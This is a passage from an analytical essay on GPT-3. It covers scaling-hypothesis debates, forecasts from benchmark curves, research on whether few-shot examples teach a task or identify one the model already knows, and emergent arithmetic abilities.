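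Daniel Kokotajlo replied that the GPT-2 paper had predicted that scaling up the same architecture would bring more impressive and more general abilities, and that OpenAI had now confirmed this. He had half expected a hidden catch. His confidence that language models could be scaled up rose from perhaps 60 to 90 percent, and his credence that some sort of transformative AI was less than five years away rose from about 20 to 30 percent. In odds, the first is a sixfold increase and the second less than twofold, so he took GPT-3 as strong evidence that scaling would keep working and much weaker evidence that transformative AI was near. Another commenter's confidence that scaling current techniques would produce superintelligence rose from below 30 to above 60 percent.

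The commenter dxu went through the same graphs and picked out eight tasks with an apparent "phase change". On BoolQ, CB and the third round of ANLI, scores were flat or noisy up to 13 billion parameters and jumped at 175 billion. On the other five, including arithmetic and one of the word puzzles, scores began rising in smaller models. dxu argued that a flat curve could mean either that the architecture is unsuited to the task or that the models are still too small and a jump is yet to come, and asked why anyone should favour the first explanation.

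After looking at the graphs again, nostalgebraist thought that the supposed jumps were indistinguishable from noise. This is plausible for CB, whose development set has fewer than 60 questions, so a single answer moves the score by nearly two points. It is less plausible for BoolQ, where few-shot accuracy rose from 70.2 to 77.5 percent on more than 3,000 questions. That rise is too large to be explained by luck in the choice of questions, although the choice of examples in the prompt may have contributed. Even a real jump would not prove a phase change, because OpenAI had trained no models between 13 and 175 billion parameters, and a steady rise across that range would look the same.

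A later comment reported that a user had closed half of the gap on WiC just by rewriting the prompt. If so, the flat curve for WiC was partly a result of OpenAI's wording and was a poor guide to what larger models could do.

nostalgebraist later wrote that the post "holds up well in hindsight". He still thought that calling few-shot prompting "meta-learning" had caused a lot of confusion, and that the GPT-3 paper focused mostly on matching the results of BERT, a much smaller model from 2018, instead of showing what GPT-3 could newly do. He withdrew his complaint that the model did not deserve its name and his remark that the paper was about the least interesting transformer paper one could imagine in 2020. He now said it was valuable to learn what happens across such a large gap in scale, even if the answer was "nothing especially novel". He continued to believe that large transformers are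 fundamentally like small ones, but admitted that he had been overconfident about this and had mistaken it for a consensus.

His forecast about fine-tuning was half right. The models that followed GPT-3 did need further training to become widely useful. But he had expected people to fine-tune a separate model for each task, and few do. Companies mostly trained the models to follow instructions in general, and users specified the task in the prompt.

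### Turning the curves into forecasts

Neither side in the thread had extrapolated the curves. Lukas Finnveden did so that December in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020), which plotted the few-shot scores against each model's loss instead of its size. OpenAI had trained all eight models on the same 300 billion tokens, far more than the small ones needed and barely enough for the largest. The small models were therefore unusually good for their size, which makes any trend plotted against size look flatter than it should. This may explain some of the flatness nostalgebraist had noticed.

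Finnveden sorted the tasks into 11 categories and rescaled each score so that 0 meant chance and 1 meant the best achievable result. He then extended the trends with both straight lines and S-shaped curves that level off near the top. He estimated how much computation each loss would take using the formula from Kaplan and colleagues that allows for limited data.

Most categories improved at similar rates and in fairly straight lines, and GPT-3 performed about as well as the smaller models' results suggested it would. The exceptions were arithmetic, word puzzles and ANLI. Arithmetic had ten benchmarks, compared with about four and a half in the average category, so its sudden rise had made OpenAI's overall average appear to accelerate. Finnveden suspected that arithmetic and the word puzzles improved suddenly because they are narrow tasks that become easy once a model has learned the method.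 The results made him less inclined to expect big surprises from scale alone, but he also thought the trend was unlikely to stop suddenly, which gives some support to Gwern's view.

He forecast that reaching close-to-optimal scores would take at least a thousand times as much computation, at a cost of about $1 billion in 2020 prices. He thought that simply scaling up GPT-3 would more likely than not get there with 100,000 to a million times as much computation, for $100 billion to $1 trillion. Better methods might reduce that by a factor of ten, and cheaper hardware would then bring the cost down to between $1 billion and $10 billion. He expected that a model this good could easily be adapted to customer service, routine assistant work and much research assistance, but would probably not automate most of the economy.

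The scores rose sooner than that. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, was not among Finnveden's benchmarks but dates from the same year. Understanding AI, a newsletter, gives GPT-3's score as 43.9 percent, GPT-4's in 2023 as 86.4 percent and GPT-4.1's in 2025 as 90.2 percent. Random guessing would score 25 percent, and because some questions contain errors, the highest score a model can legitimately reach is about 93 percent. On a scale like Finnveden's, GPT-3 was 28 percent of the way from chance to the maximum, GPT-4 was 90 percent and GPT-4.1 was 96 percent.

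It probably took less computation, too. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). That is less than about 320 times the computation used to train GPT-3, and below even Finnveden's thousandfold minimum. He had allowed for this, writing that he would not be surprised if methods became ten or a hundred times more efficient within five years. The comparison is imperfect because recent models go through further training that his curves did not cover. Still, his estimate for simply scaling up GPT-3 now looks like a poor guide to what the field needed, because the field did more than add scale.

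His basic method has held up better than his numerical estimates. *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) examined 36 model sizes across 11 architectures and five orders of magnitude of computation. Overall performance on MMLU and BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied tasks, rose fairly smoothly with scale and was consistent with an S-shaped curve.

### Scale, reinforcement learning and better algorithms

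Two years after the GPT-3 paper, Gwern had not changed his mind. "The curves have not bent", he wrote in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, though he allowed that the next two years might finally disappoint. He expected parameter counts to stop growing, since new results showed that existing models had been trained on too little data for their size. He also made predictions that bear directly on the strong form. He wrote that larger vision models would stop misclassifying adversarial examples, which are images subtly altered to cause errors, and that simpler networks might do without attention altogether, because differences in architecture disappear at scale. In his 2025 notes, he describes the claim about adversarial examples as "not yet proven" and the networks without attention as still distinctly inferior, so architecture has mattered more than the purest version of the strong form implies.

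OpenAI's chief scientist still defends the pretraining thesis. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that the many techniques in modern AI are mostly "harnessing" intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large amount of data. He also published the losses of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5, measured on the company's own code. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, took the figures as confirmation that pretraining was still producing gains. According to Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Six years after GPT-3, the premise that no limit is in sight still holds for the loss.

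The link between loss and ability has held up less well. Radar Digital reports that measures of what OpenAI's models can do have not sped up to match. If the last fractions of a bit are the most valuable, the effect of a sevenfold acceleration should have been obvious in those measures. The loss on one company's code may be a poor proxy for the loss on text in general, and researchers do not yet agree on how to interpret the mismatch.

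Abilities can also improve while the pretraining loss stays the same. After pretraining, companies now train their models at length with reinforcement learning, on tasks such as mathematics and programming problems. The loss that Pachocki published is measured before this stage. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's index of abilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, a model trained to reason at length, but scored 137 to o3's 149. The test configurations differed, so small differences on the index mean little. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated this effect for models whose weights are public. Among those with equally good base models, ability rose about half as fast as at the open-weight frontier, with a confidence interval of 35 to 75 percent.

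This counts against the idea that text prediction alone would be enough, but Gwern had not claimed that. In 2020 he called GPT "not the whole picture, but a big part", and imagined a much larger model of text, images and video as the backbone of an agent trained by reinforcement learning on thousands of tasks. Reinforcement learning fits his definition of the hypothesis, which is about learning algorithms and diverse experiences.

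Jared Kaplan, the first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, has raised a harder problem for the strong form of the hypothesis. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years, though he still called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. If better methods have produced most of the growth, it may have been wrong to say that one can simply train larger networks.

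Whether the strong form of the scaling hypothesis holds depends on what the better methods do. Suppose an improvement lets a model reach a given ability with a tenth of the computation. If the old method could have reached the same ability with ten times as much computation, the strong form could be true and still be a bad description of how progress happened, because people found a method that needed less computation than scaling alone. The strong form would be false if the old method could never have reached that ability at any affordable scale. Kaplan's statement does not distinguish these cases. The direct test would be to train GPT-3's design on plain web text with 10^26 operations, but no company has a commercial reason to do that.

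Small-scale experiments give some idea of what the improvements were. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models with every combination of the public model designs and public datasets of 2019 to 2025, using up to 10^19 operations. Better data cut the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. The datasets had become both larger and cleaner. More text fits the scaling hypothesis, while careful filtering is closer to the patient engineering that Gwern thought scale would make unnecessary. But Patel and Han expect filtering to matter less for large models, which have room for some low-quality text. They also think new model designs helped mainly by preventing training from breaking down, which made it possible to use larger amounts of computation.

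It is therefore hard to separate the contributions of algorithms and scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a new design saves 10 percent in a small training run but makes a large one four times as efficient. Someone who measured the gain at the larger scale would credit most of it to the algorithm, although the algorithm would have helped little without the scale.

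Kaplan's statement rules out the simplest reading of GPT-3, that it only needed to be larger to become much more capable. It gives little support to the weak form, since the companies did not build a brain module by module. They kept one general kind of network, trained it on far more data and tasks, and improved nearly every part of the process.

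## Do examples teach a task or identify one already learned?

GPT-3 may learn a task from the examples in its prompt or only recognise one that it already knows. If it learns from the examples, the gap between its few-shot and zero-shot scores measures a general ability to learn, and a gap that widens with model size suggests that this ability grows with scale. If the examples only identify the task, the gap measures knowledge that was already in the weights but that the zero-shot prompt did not bring out. In that case there is less reason to expect larger models to master unfamiliar tasks, and more reason to suspect that the prompt caused low scores elsewhere.

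### From recognition to learning from scratch

Brown and colleagues discussed this question among the limitations of their work and described a spectrum of possibilities. At one end, the training text contains examples just like those in the test. Further along, the model recognises a familiar task in a different format, or adapts to a particular style of a general task such as question answering. At the far end, it learns a skill "entirely de novo". They thought GPT-3's position on the spectrum probably varied by task. Translation must be learned in training, while unscrambling words and using made-up words seemed likely to be learned from the prompt. They added that it is also unclear which skills people learn from scratch.

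The made-up words show how recognition and learning can occur together. One prompt defined "to farduddle" as jumping up and down really fast and asked for a sentence using the word. GPT-3 wrote about a little sister who "started doing these crazy farduddles". The meaning came from the prompt, but the skill of using a newly defined word could have come from training, since many texts define a term and then use it. nostalgebraist found this test more remarkable than most of the benchmarks and was puzzled that OpenAI had tried it only six times.

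### Fifty sums

For the arithmetic tests, OpenAI put 50 solved problems in the prompt. nostalgebraist argued that this was hard to make sense of, whether examples teach a task or identify one already learned. He accepted that GPT-3 had not just memorised the answers, and considered two other things it might be doing, probably in combination.

If GPT-3 had learned real arithmetic from its training text, the examples should hardly matter, because nobody who can add needs 50 sums to see that addition is wanted. He asked what the fiftieth example could convey that the first 49 had not, and whether it was meant to rule out "trollish formal systems that look like addition 98% of the time."

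Or it might have a general ability to work out the rules of a formal system from examples, with ordinary addition as one case among many. It could then also handle "fake arithmetics", in which the plus sign means something else. The examples would be essential, but the ability would be "wild", a kind of general intelligence that doesn't depend on language. If OpenAI believed its model could do this, he wondered why the paper didn't say so. He guessed that OpenAI was distinguishing between knowing how to do a task and knowing that it is the task at hand, and he thought arithmetic was a very poor way to test that distinction.

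This is a good objection to treating arithmetic as a clear case of learning from examples, but a weaker argument that the results make no sense. OpenAI's use of 50 examples doesn't show that the model needed 50, and on two-digit addition the first example accounted for nearly all of the largest model's gain. The dilemma also leaves out the possibility that a model can add, but unreliably. Whether this unreliability could explain a need for many examples depends on how much evidence each one provides.

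### Identification as Bayesian inference

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) gave the identification account a mathematical form. It assumes that each training document has a hidden "concept" that governs how its text continues. A short biography, for instance, tends to go from name to nationality to occupation. To predict a document's later sentences, the model has to infer the concept from the earlier ones.

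A few-shot prompt can set off the same inference. Suppose the prompt contains "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", followed by "Marie Curie was". The model infers that the lines share the biography concept and predicts "Polish". In symbols,

```
p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt) d(concept)
```

The first factor is the probability of an output if a given concept is the right one. The second is the probability of that concept given the prompt. The integral averages the first factor over all concepts, giving more weight to the more likely ones. As the number of examples grows, nearly all of the probability moves to one concept, and the model's prediction becomes the prediction for that concept.

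Few-shot prompts don't look like ordinary text. Biographies rarely jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", so the prompt is improbable even under the right concept. Xie and colleagues proved that the model's predictions still approach the best possible as the number of examples goes to infinity, provided that each example contains enough evidence against every rival concept to outweigh these jumps. Longer examples help because they contain more ordinary text for each jump. The proof assumes that the model has learned the distribution of its training text perfectly, that each document comes from a hidden Markov model (a process that moves between unseen states and emits a token from each), and that the wanted concept occurred in training.

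The theory was tested on artificial text, about 10 million tokens generated from five concepts. Small transformers trained on this text did better when prompts contained more examples or longer ones. In-context learning failed when the prompts came from five new concepts. It also failed in a model trained on a single concept, which had never needed to infer which concept applied.

A network that has learned only five concepts may have nothing it could combine into a sixth, so results from it are weak evidence about what a model trained on much of the web could do. Xie and colleagues suggested that a model might handle some unseen concepts by pairing syntax and meaning in ways that its training text did not.

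### How identification alone could widen the gap

A simplified version of the account, with a single rival to the wanted task, uses Bayes' rule in terms of odds:

```
odds after n examples = starting odds × r^n
```

Here r is how many times more probable an example is under the wanted task than under the rival, so each example multiplies the wanted task's odds by r. Suppose those odds start at 1 to 1,000. Three examples bring them to even if r is 10, but it takes about ten if r is 2, since 2 to the tenth power is 1,024.

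Two hypothetical models have learned the task equally well. Each answers 80 percent of the questions correctly if it has identified the task and none if it hasn't. They differ only in r, and their expected scores, in percent, are as follows.

| Examples in the prompt | Odds double with each example | Odds grow tenfold with each example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 40.0 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 79.2 |
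| 10 | 40.5 | 80.0 |
| 20 | 79.9 | 80.0 |

With five examples, the few-shot gap is about 2 points for one model and 79 for the other, although neither has learned anything about how to do the task.

Larger models could well have a higher r. Suppose a large model gives "fromage" a probability of 0.5 after "cheese" if the text is a translation exercise, and 0.05 if it is something else. The pair then multiplies the odds of translation by 10. A smaller model with worse French might give probabilities of 0.1 and 0.05, so the same pair only doubles the odds. Better French therefore makes each example stronger evidence that the task is translation. So a gap that widens with model size is compatible with examples only identifying a task the model has already learned.

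The same reasoning makes nostalgebraist's objection more precise. A pair of two-digit numbers has fewer than 200 possible sums, so for a model that adds reliably, each correct example should multiply the odds that the task is addition rather than random numbers by more than 100. Two or three examples would be plenty. A model would need 50 examples to overcome odds of 1 to 1,000 if each multiplied the odds by only 1.15, but that model's answers would be hardly better than guesses. So identification can't explain why a model that adds well would need 50 examples.

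In this simple version, the slower model also catches up given enough examples. On OpenAI's symbol-removal task, the 13-billion-parameter model was still 40 points behind the largest model after a hundred examples, so it was probably worse at the task itself and not just slower to recognise it.

Xie and colleagues' evidence that size helps is weak. Transformers with 12 and 16 layers reached the same loss on held-out text, but the 16-layer model scored 84.7 percent (±3.4) on the few-shot prompts and the 12-layer model 81.2 percent (±7.1), a difference that could be chance. With the largest of the three vocabularies, both scored about 98 percent. An LSTM, an older type of network, scored 95.8 percent on the prompts from the first comparison, though it was smaller than any of the transformers.

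### Prompts without examples

If examples only identify the task, a well-chosen prompt without examples should work as well. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, tested this on French-to-English translation with two of the models in OpenAI's API. On Curie, the larger of the two, OpenAI's zero-shot prompt scored 18.7 on BLEU, and ten examples in OpenAI's format raised this to 27.9. A plainer prompt, with "French:" before the sentence and "English:" after it, scored 33.3 with no examples.

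Adding one example to the plainer prompt lowered the score to 27.6, apparently because the model treated the example as the start of a story to continue. With ten examples, the score recovered to 33.4. A prompt that attributed the translation to a "masterful French translator" scored 32.9 without examples. Reynolds and McDonell concluded that few-shot examples mostly serve to locate a task the model has already learned, which they called "task location".

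Reynolds and McDonell's best zero-shot score was still below the 38.3 that OpenAI published for the 13-billion-parameter model with 64 examples. They took Curie to be that model, but later researchers put it at 6.7 billion parameters. OpenAI's figure for that size was 36.4, so the shortfall may be smaller than it looks. The choice of task is a bigger limitation, because Brown and colleagues had already said that GPT-3 must have learned translation in training. Reynolds and McDonell reported similar improvements on question-answering tests but gave no scores for them. The translation result shows that the published zero-shot scores were too low on at least one task, but it doesn't rule out learning from examples on others.

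### Examples with the wrong answers

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), Min, Lyu and colleagues compared prompts whose examples had correct labels with prompts whose examples had randomly drawn labels, so that a positive film review might be labelled "negative". The prompts normally held 16 examples. The experiments used 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets and six language models with between 774 million and 175 billion parameters, each with two scoring methods.

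Random labels lowered scores by an average of 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice, and by at most about 5 points in nearly all cases. Other parts of the examples mattered more. In most set-ups, replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences lowered scores by 3 to 16 points. When the models had to predict a label directly, replacing the labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points. Giving only the texts or only the labels was about as bad as giving no examples, or worse.

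So on these tests, most of the gap between zero-shot and few-shot scores did not depend on the examples being labelled correctly. The examples showed the model what kind of text to expect, which answers were possible and how to lay out a reply. Min and colleagues wrote that, if learning means capturing the link between inputs and labels in the prompt, their findings suggest that language models "do not learn new tasks at test time". They allowed that adapting to the format and the range of answers is also learning in a broader sense. Their results also raise the zero-shot baseline, because anyone with unlabelled texts can attach random labels to them and get nearly the few-shot score.

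This conclusion was too general. The labels were ordinary words such as "positive", which the model could already connect with the texts. Some of the study's results also count against the conclusion. With GPT-J, an open model of 6 billion parameters, random labels lowered scores by nearly 14 points on one set of financial news, and labels that were always wrong lowered them by nearly 10 points on classification overall. The study tested GPT-3 itself on only six of the 26 datasets.

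### Labels that contradict what the model knows

A stricter test is to reverse every label in the examples, so that they conflict with what the model learned in training. Wei and colleagues (2023) did this in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, using six binary classification tasks with 16 examples per class. They kept the correct answers for the test questions, so a model that usually scored 90 percent would still score 90 if it ignored the reversal, and 10 if it followed it perfectly.

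As Wei and colleagues reversed more of the labels in the examples, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002, measured against the correct labels, fell from 90.3 percent to 22.5 percent, so the model mostly followed the examples. The standard version of Google's PaLM fell as low as 31 percent, while small models hardly changed their answers. The PaLM results are the better evidence that size matters, because the models with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters had the same training data. OpenAI had not disclosed the size of text-davinci-002 and had also trained it to follow instructions.

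GPT-3 did not pass this test. Even the version with 175 billion parameters only dropped to about chance accuracy, so Wei and colleagues counted it among the "small" models. The reversed labels did affect it, since a model that used the examples only to recognise the task should have kept a high score, but they weren't enough to make it consistently give the opposite answers.

They also replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", so that only the examples could show which label went with which kind of text. This hurt small models much more than large ones. On RTE, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM performed at about chance with 8 and 62 billion parameters and well above it with 540 billion.

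Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, separated recognising a task from learning one in the GPT-3 models and two other model families by comparing three kinds of label on 16 classification datasets. Random labels let a model recognise the task but not learn a mapping from text to label. Arbitrary symbols, such as numbers assigned afresh for each question, force it to learn the mapping. Correct labels allow both.

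With random labels, scores stayed about the same at every model size and with any number of examples. Even the 350-million-parameter GPT-3 scored about 10 points above the baseline with eight examples. With arbitrary labels, scores rose with model size. The larger models improved as they got more examples, while small models gained little. The 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 needed only 16 examples to match its score with the correct labels.

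These results suggest that faster identification does not explain all of GPT-3's widening gap. On these datasets, larger models were better at learning a task from examples but no better at recognising one. But classification with familiar labels may be so easy to recognise that there was no room for improvement, and faster identification could still matter on tasks with a less obvious format. Scores with arbitrary labels also rose less steeply with scale on harder tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another.

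The learning here is modest, because the model can already distinguish good reviews from bad ones and only has to learn which symbol stands for each. Pan and colleagues acknowledged that a model might do this by connecting the pattern in the prompt with concepts from its training, which would be an advanced form of recognition. It could likewise recognize reversed labels as the familiar task of saying the opposite.

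### Induction heads and a constant score

Olsson and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, looked inside the network for a mechanism behind in-context learning. An attention head is a unit in a transformer that looks back at earlier tokens. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. If "Mrs Dalloway" appeared a page ago and the text now reads "Mrs", the head makes "Dalloway" more likely. Some induction heads also match similar tokens, not just identical ones, and Olsson and colleagues found one that helps with translation.

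Induction heads form during a short phase early in training, when models with more than one layer acquire most of their ability to use context. The timing doesn't seem to depend on model size. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider could predict it from just the batch size (the amount of text processed per training step) and the context length.

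To measure in-context learning, Olsson and colleagues subtracted the loss on the 50th token of a text from the loss on the 500th. A large drop in loss means the extra context helps a lot. Once the induction heads had formed, the drop was about the same in all their models, from tiny two-layer networks to one with 13 billion parameters. They called this "one of the stranger observations" in the paper. The result seems to contradict OpenAI's claim that larger models make better use of context.

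Part of the answer is that the score covers everything a model picks up from ordinary text, such as names, topic and style. Little of that text resembles a few-shot prompt. The score also starts at the 50th token, while most of the large models' advantage appears within the first ten. Large models make good use of very little context, which helps when a prompt contains only a few short examples.

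The remaining difference is between loss and accuracy. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives the right token, so equal drops in loss multiply that probability by equal factors. Suppose context lowers the loss by 0.4 nats in both a small and a large model, which multiplies the probability by about 1.5. The right answer might go from 0.10 to 0.15 in the small model and from 0.40 to 0.60 in the large one. If a wrong answer started at 0.45 in both, only the large model would now answer correctly, and its accuracy on this question would rise from 0 to 100 percent while the small model's stayed at 0. Equal drops in loss can therefore produce a widening gap in accuracy, much as GPT-3's gaps on Natural Questions widened in percentage points but not in log-odds.

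Olsson and colleagues did not think the identification account would remove the safety concern. Even if a prompt only locates a behaviour the model has already learned, that behaviour could be surprising and unwanted in its new setting. They found no evidence that the network contains an optimisation process with its own objective, a possibility that had worried some researchers.

### Tasks that could not have been in the training text

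Recent studies have tested models on tasks whose answers they could not have memorized. In *Illusion or Algorithm?*, Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025) tested the Pythia models, a series of base models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, on prompts made of random tokens. In one task, a random sequence appears twice in the prompt, and the model has to predict the token that followed it the first time. Every model with at least 410 million parameters got more than 90 percent right. Because the sequences were random, the models must have taken the answer from the prompt.

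The models were much worse at another simple rule. Each example showed four random tokens and then repeated the one in a certain position. The 12-billion-parameter model got 90 percent right when the rule was to repeat the last token and 78 percent when it was to repeat the first. For the second token it got 22 percent, no better than picking one of the four at random, and Llama 3.1, a newer model with 8 billion parameters, got 40 percent. Copying was also less reliable with rare tokens at every model size. Niu and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is neither pure memorisation nor the execution of a general algorithm, which would work equally well for any token.

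Shinto and colleagues (2025), in *To What Extent Can In-Context Learning Solve Unseen Tasks?*, came close to testing nostalgebraist's fake arithmetics. They trained a model on rules of the form z = ax + by, where it had to infer a and b from the examples in the prompt. The model could handle rules that its training had partly covered, but not rules outside that range. Training on a wider variety of rules helped. Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?*, similarly found that models given a new task tended to apply whichever function from training had the lowest error on it. When that function happens to fit well, the model can appear to have learned the new task.

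In the largest of these studies, *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, de Wynter (2025) argues that in-context learning meets the mathematical definition of learning but is a poor way of doing it. He tested four models on nine formal tasks and collected 1.89 million predictions from each. According to a summary on joshuaberkowitz.us, *Is In-Context Learning - Learning?*, accuracy was 94 percent on pattern matching, 61 percent on reversal and about 16 percent on sums involving a vending machine. With many examples in the prompt, the choice of model and the wording of the prompt made little difference. But the models relied on regularities in the examples, and accuracy fell when the test questions came from a different distribution. A general learner should have performed more evenly on tasks that are formally alike.

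*Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, a 2025 paper, describes an experiment in which researchers record a network's internal state after it has processed some examples, then insert that state while it processes a question with no examples or instructions. The network then does the task the examples showed. This fits the view that examples identify a task already learned, since the inserted state works like a pointer to a task, but a rule that the network had just worked out could be stored in the same way.

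Experiments with small models suggest that training can produce either behaviour. Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, extend the Bayesian account to a model that weighs two kinds of predictor, one that has memorised the training tasks and one that generalises to new ones. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) shows a progression from generalising to memorising in kernel regression, a simple method that predicts from the similarity between inputs. With 16 training tasks, each a different linear rule, the method first learned the average task. Given more data, it could also learn unseen tasks from the prompt, and with still more, it memorised the 16. A learner that will only ever meet those 16 tasks does best by identifying which of them each prompt contains. Web text contains far more tasks, so a language model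 may never reach the memorising stage.

Among GPT-3's own benchmarks, the factual questions are the clearest case of identification. The examples in a WebQuestions prompt ask about other facts, so they can't have taught the model the answers behind its 27-point gap. Translation and most classification with familiar labels also belong in this group. Classification with arbitrary labels requires some learning from the prompt, and the largest GPT-3 could do it in Pan and colleagues' tests. The word puzzles are harder to place. Brown and colleagues thought GPT-3 learned them from the prompt, but the web contains plenty of anagrams and garbled words, and a model that had already learned to restore garbled words could score well on symbol removal.

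## Abilities that nobody trained for or predicted

Writers on GPT-3 called an ability "emergent" because nobody had trained the model for it, because nobody had forecast it, or because it appeared abruptly as models grew. These reasons often appear together in the literature, but one can be true of an ability when the others are not.

OpenAI did not train GPT-3 to pass as a journalist, but people could barely tell the largest model's short news articles from real ones. Brown and colleagues showed about 80 Americans per model a mix of articles by journalists and by the model, and asked which were which. Participants were right 76 percent of the time with the 125-million-parameter model, 62 percent with the 2.7-billion model, 55 percent with the 13-billion model and 52 percent with the largest, where guessing would give 50. Accuracy fell gradually, if unevenly, as the models grew, so someone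 who knew the smaller models' results could have roughly guessed the largest model's.

Arithmetic is GPT-3's best case for all three claims at once.

### Ten tests of arithmetic

OpenAI wrote ten arithmetic tests of 2,000 random problems each, phrased as questions such as "What is 48 plus 76?" Only the exact answer counted. The table shows percent accuracy when the prompt included 50 worked examples.

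| Test | 125 million | 2.7 billion | 6.7 billion | 13 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | 2.00 | 8.90 | 11.9 | 55.5 | 100.0 |
| Two-digit subtraction | 1.15 | 7.35 | 13.6 | 52.4 | 98.9 |
| Three-digit addition | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 8.40 | 80.4 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 0.05 | 0.65 | 1.05 | 9.20 | 94.2 |
| Four-digit addition | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 25.5 |
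| Five-digit addition | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 9.30 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 1.35 | 4.25 | 6.10 | 7.05 | 29.2 |

The largest GPT-3 model could do some three-digit arithmetic without examples. On addition, it scored 34.2 percent with no examples, 65.5 percent with one and 80.4 percent with fifty. On subtraction, it scored 48.3, 78.7 and 94.2 percent, respectively.

The 13-billion-parameter model got 73.0 percent of two-digit sums right with one example in the prompt, but only 55.5 percent with fifty. The gain from this model to the 175-billion-parameter one therefore depends on the number of examples: 62 percentage points with none, 27 with one and 45 with fifty.

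### Whether anyone trained for it

OpenAI did not train GPT-3 specifically to do arithmetic, but the web is full of sums, so the model might have memorised the answers. Brown and colleagues searched the training data for their three-digit addition problems, written with either a plus sign or the word "plus", and found 17 of the 2,000 (0.8 percent). In a similar search for subtraction problems, they found 2 of the 2,000 (0.1 percent). They also noticed that wrong answers often came from failing to carry a 1, which is an error in calculation rather than recall.

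The search could have missed problems written in other ways, but it is hard to believe that the model had stored 80 percent of the million possible three-digit additions. Two-digit addition is weaker evidence because the search did not cover it and it has only 10,000 possible problems, which Gwern estimates is few enough to memorise.

GPT-3 had not learned a general procedure for addition. If it had worked column by column with a constant error rate, getting 80 percent of three-digit sums right would imply about 75 percent on four-digit sums and 70 percent on five-digit ones. It scored 25.5 percent on four-digit sums and 9.3 percent on five-digit ones. Part of the reason may be the way its input splits numbers into tokens, which *The Scaling Hypothesis* says hurts its arithmetic.

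The claim that nobody trained GPT-3 to add is true only in the sense that nobody chose addition as a goal. Being able to add helps a model predict some web pages, and according to the pretraining thesis, that is enough for training to favour the ability.

### Whether anyone forecast it

OpenAI had predicted that in-context learning would improve. The GPT-3 paper's introduction calls it "plausible" that the ability would improve strongly with scale, as the loss had, and describes the 175-billion-parameter model as a test of that hypothesis. GPT-2 had already shown a weak version of the ability, scoring 4 percent on Natural Questions. Gwern's phrase "unpredicted meta-learning" is therefore too strong for GPT-3, though it may fit GPT-2.

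It is much easier to predict that a model will get better at using examples than to predict what it will then be able to do. Brown and colleagues gave no forecast for arithmetic, and the smaller models would have been a poor basis for one. A straight line in log-odds from the score of the 125-million-parameter model to that of the 6.7-billion model, extended to 175 billion, gives 39 percent on two-digit addition and 4 percent on three-digit addition. The actual scores were 100 and 80 percent. The 13-billion model would have suggested that the line was too low, since its three-digit score was already nine times that of the 6.7-billion model.

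Three years later, Samuel Bowman of New York University still thought this was normal. He wrote in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) that a model's loss is a fair guide to how useful it will be on average, but that it is largely impossible to predict when models will acquire a specific skill.

### Developmental stages

Some safety writers concluded that larger models would bring further surprises. In July 2020, the pseudonymous LessWrong user orthonormal argued in *Developmental Stages of GPTs* that the change from GPT-2 to GPT-3 resembled a step in a child's development. A network of the same design might go through a moderate number of such stages as it grew, and these might cover everything that transformative AI needs. Previously, orthonormal had thought that such an AI was one or two conceptual breakthroughs away, but now thought that it might need none and that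 GPT-6 or GPT-7 might be enough.

Two models are very little evidence for a sequence of stages. The comparison with child development also depends more on abilities appearing suddenly than the conclusion does. If abilities grow smoothly, a "stage" is just a name for a point on a curve, but the conclusion that nobody needs another breakthrough could still be true.

### Learning algorithms that nobody designed

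In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern asks "How do we predict what emerges when?" and presents in-context learning as one of many "blessings of scale", good properties that networks acquire just by being larger and training on more data. Among other evidence, Gwern cites a remark by Matthew Botvinick of DeepMind that learning to learn "just happens" in a certain kind of system.

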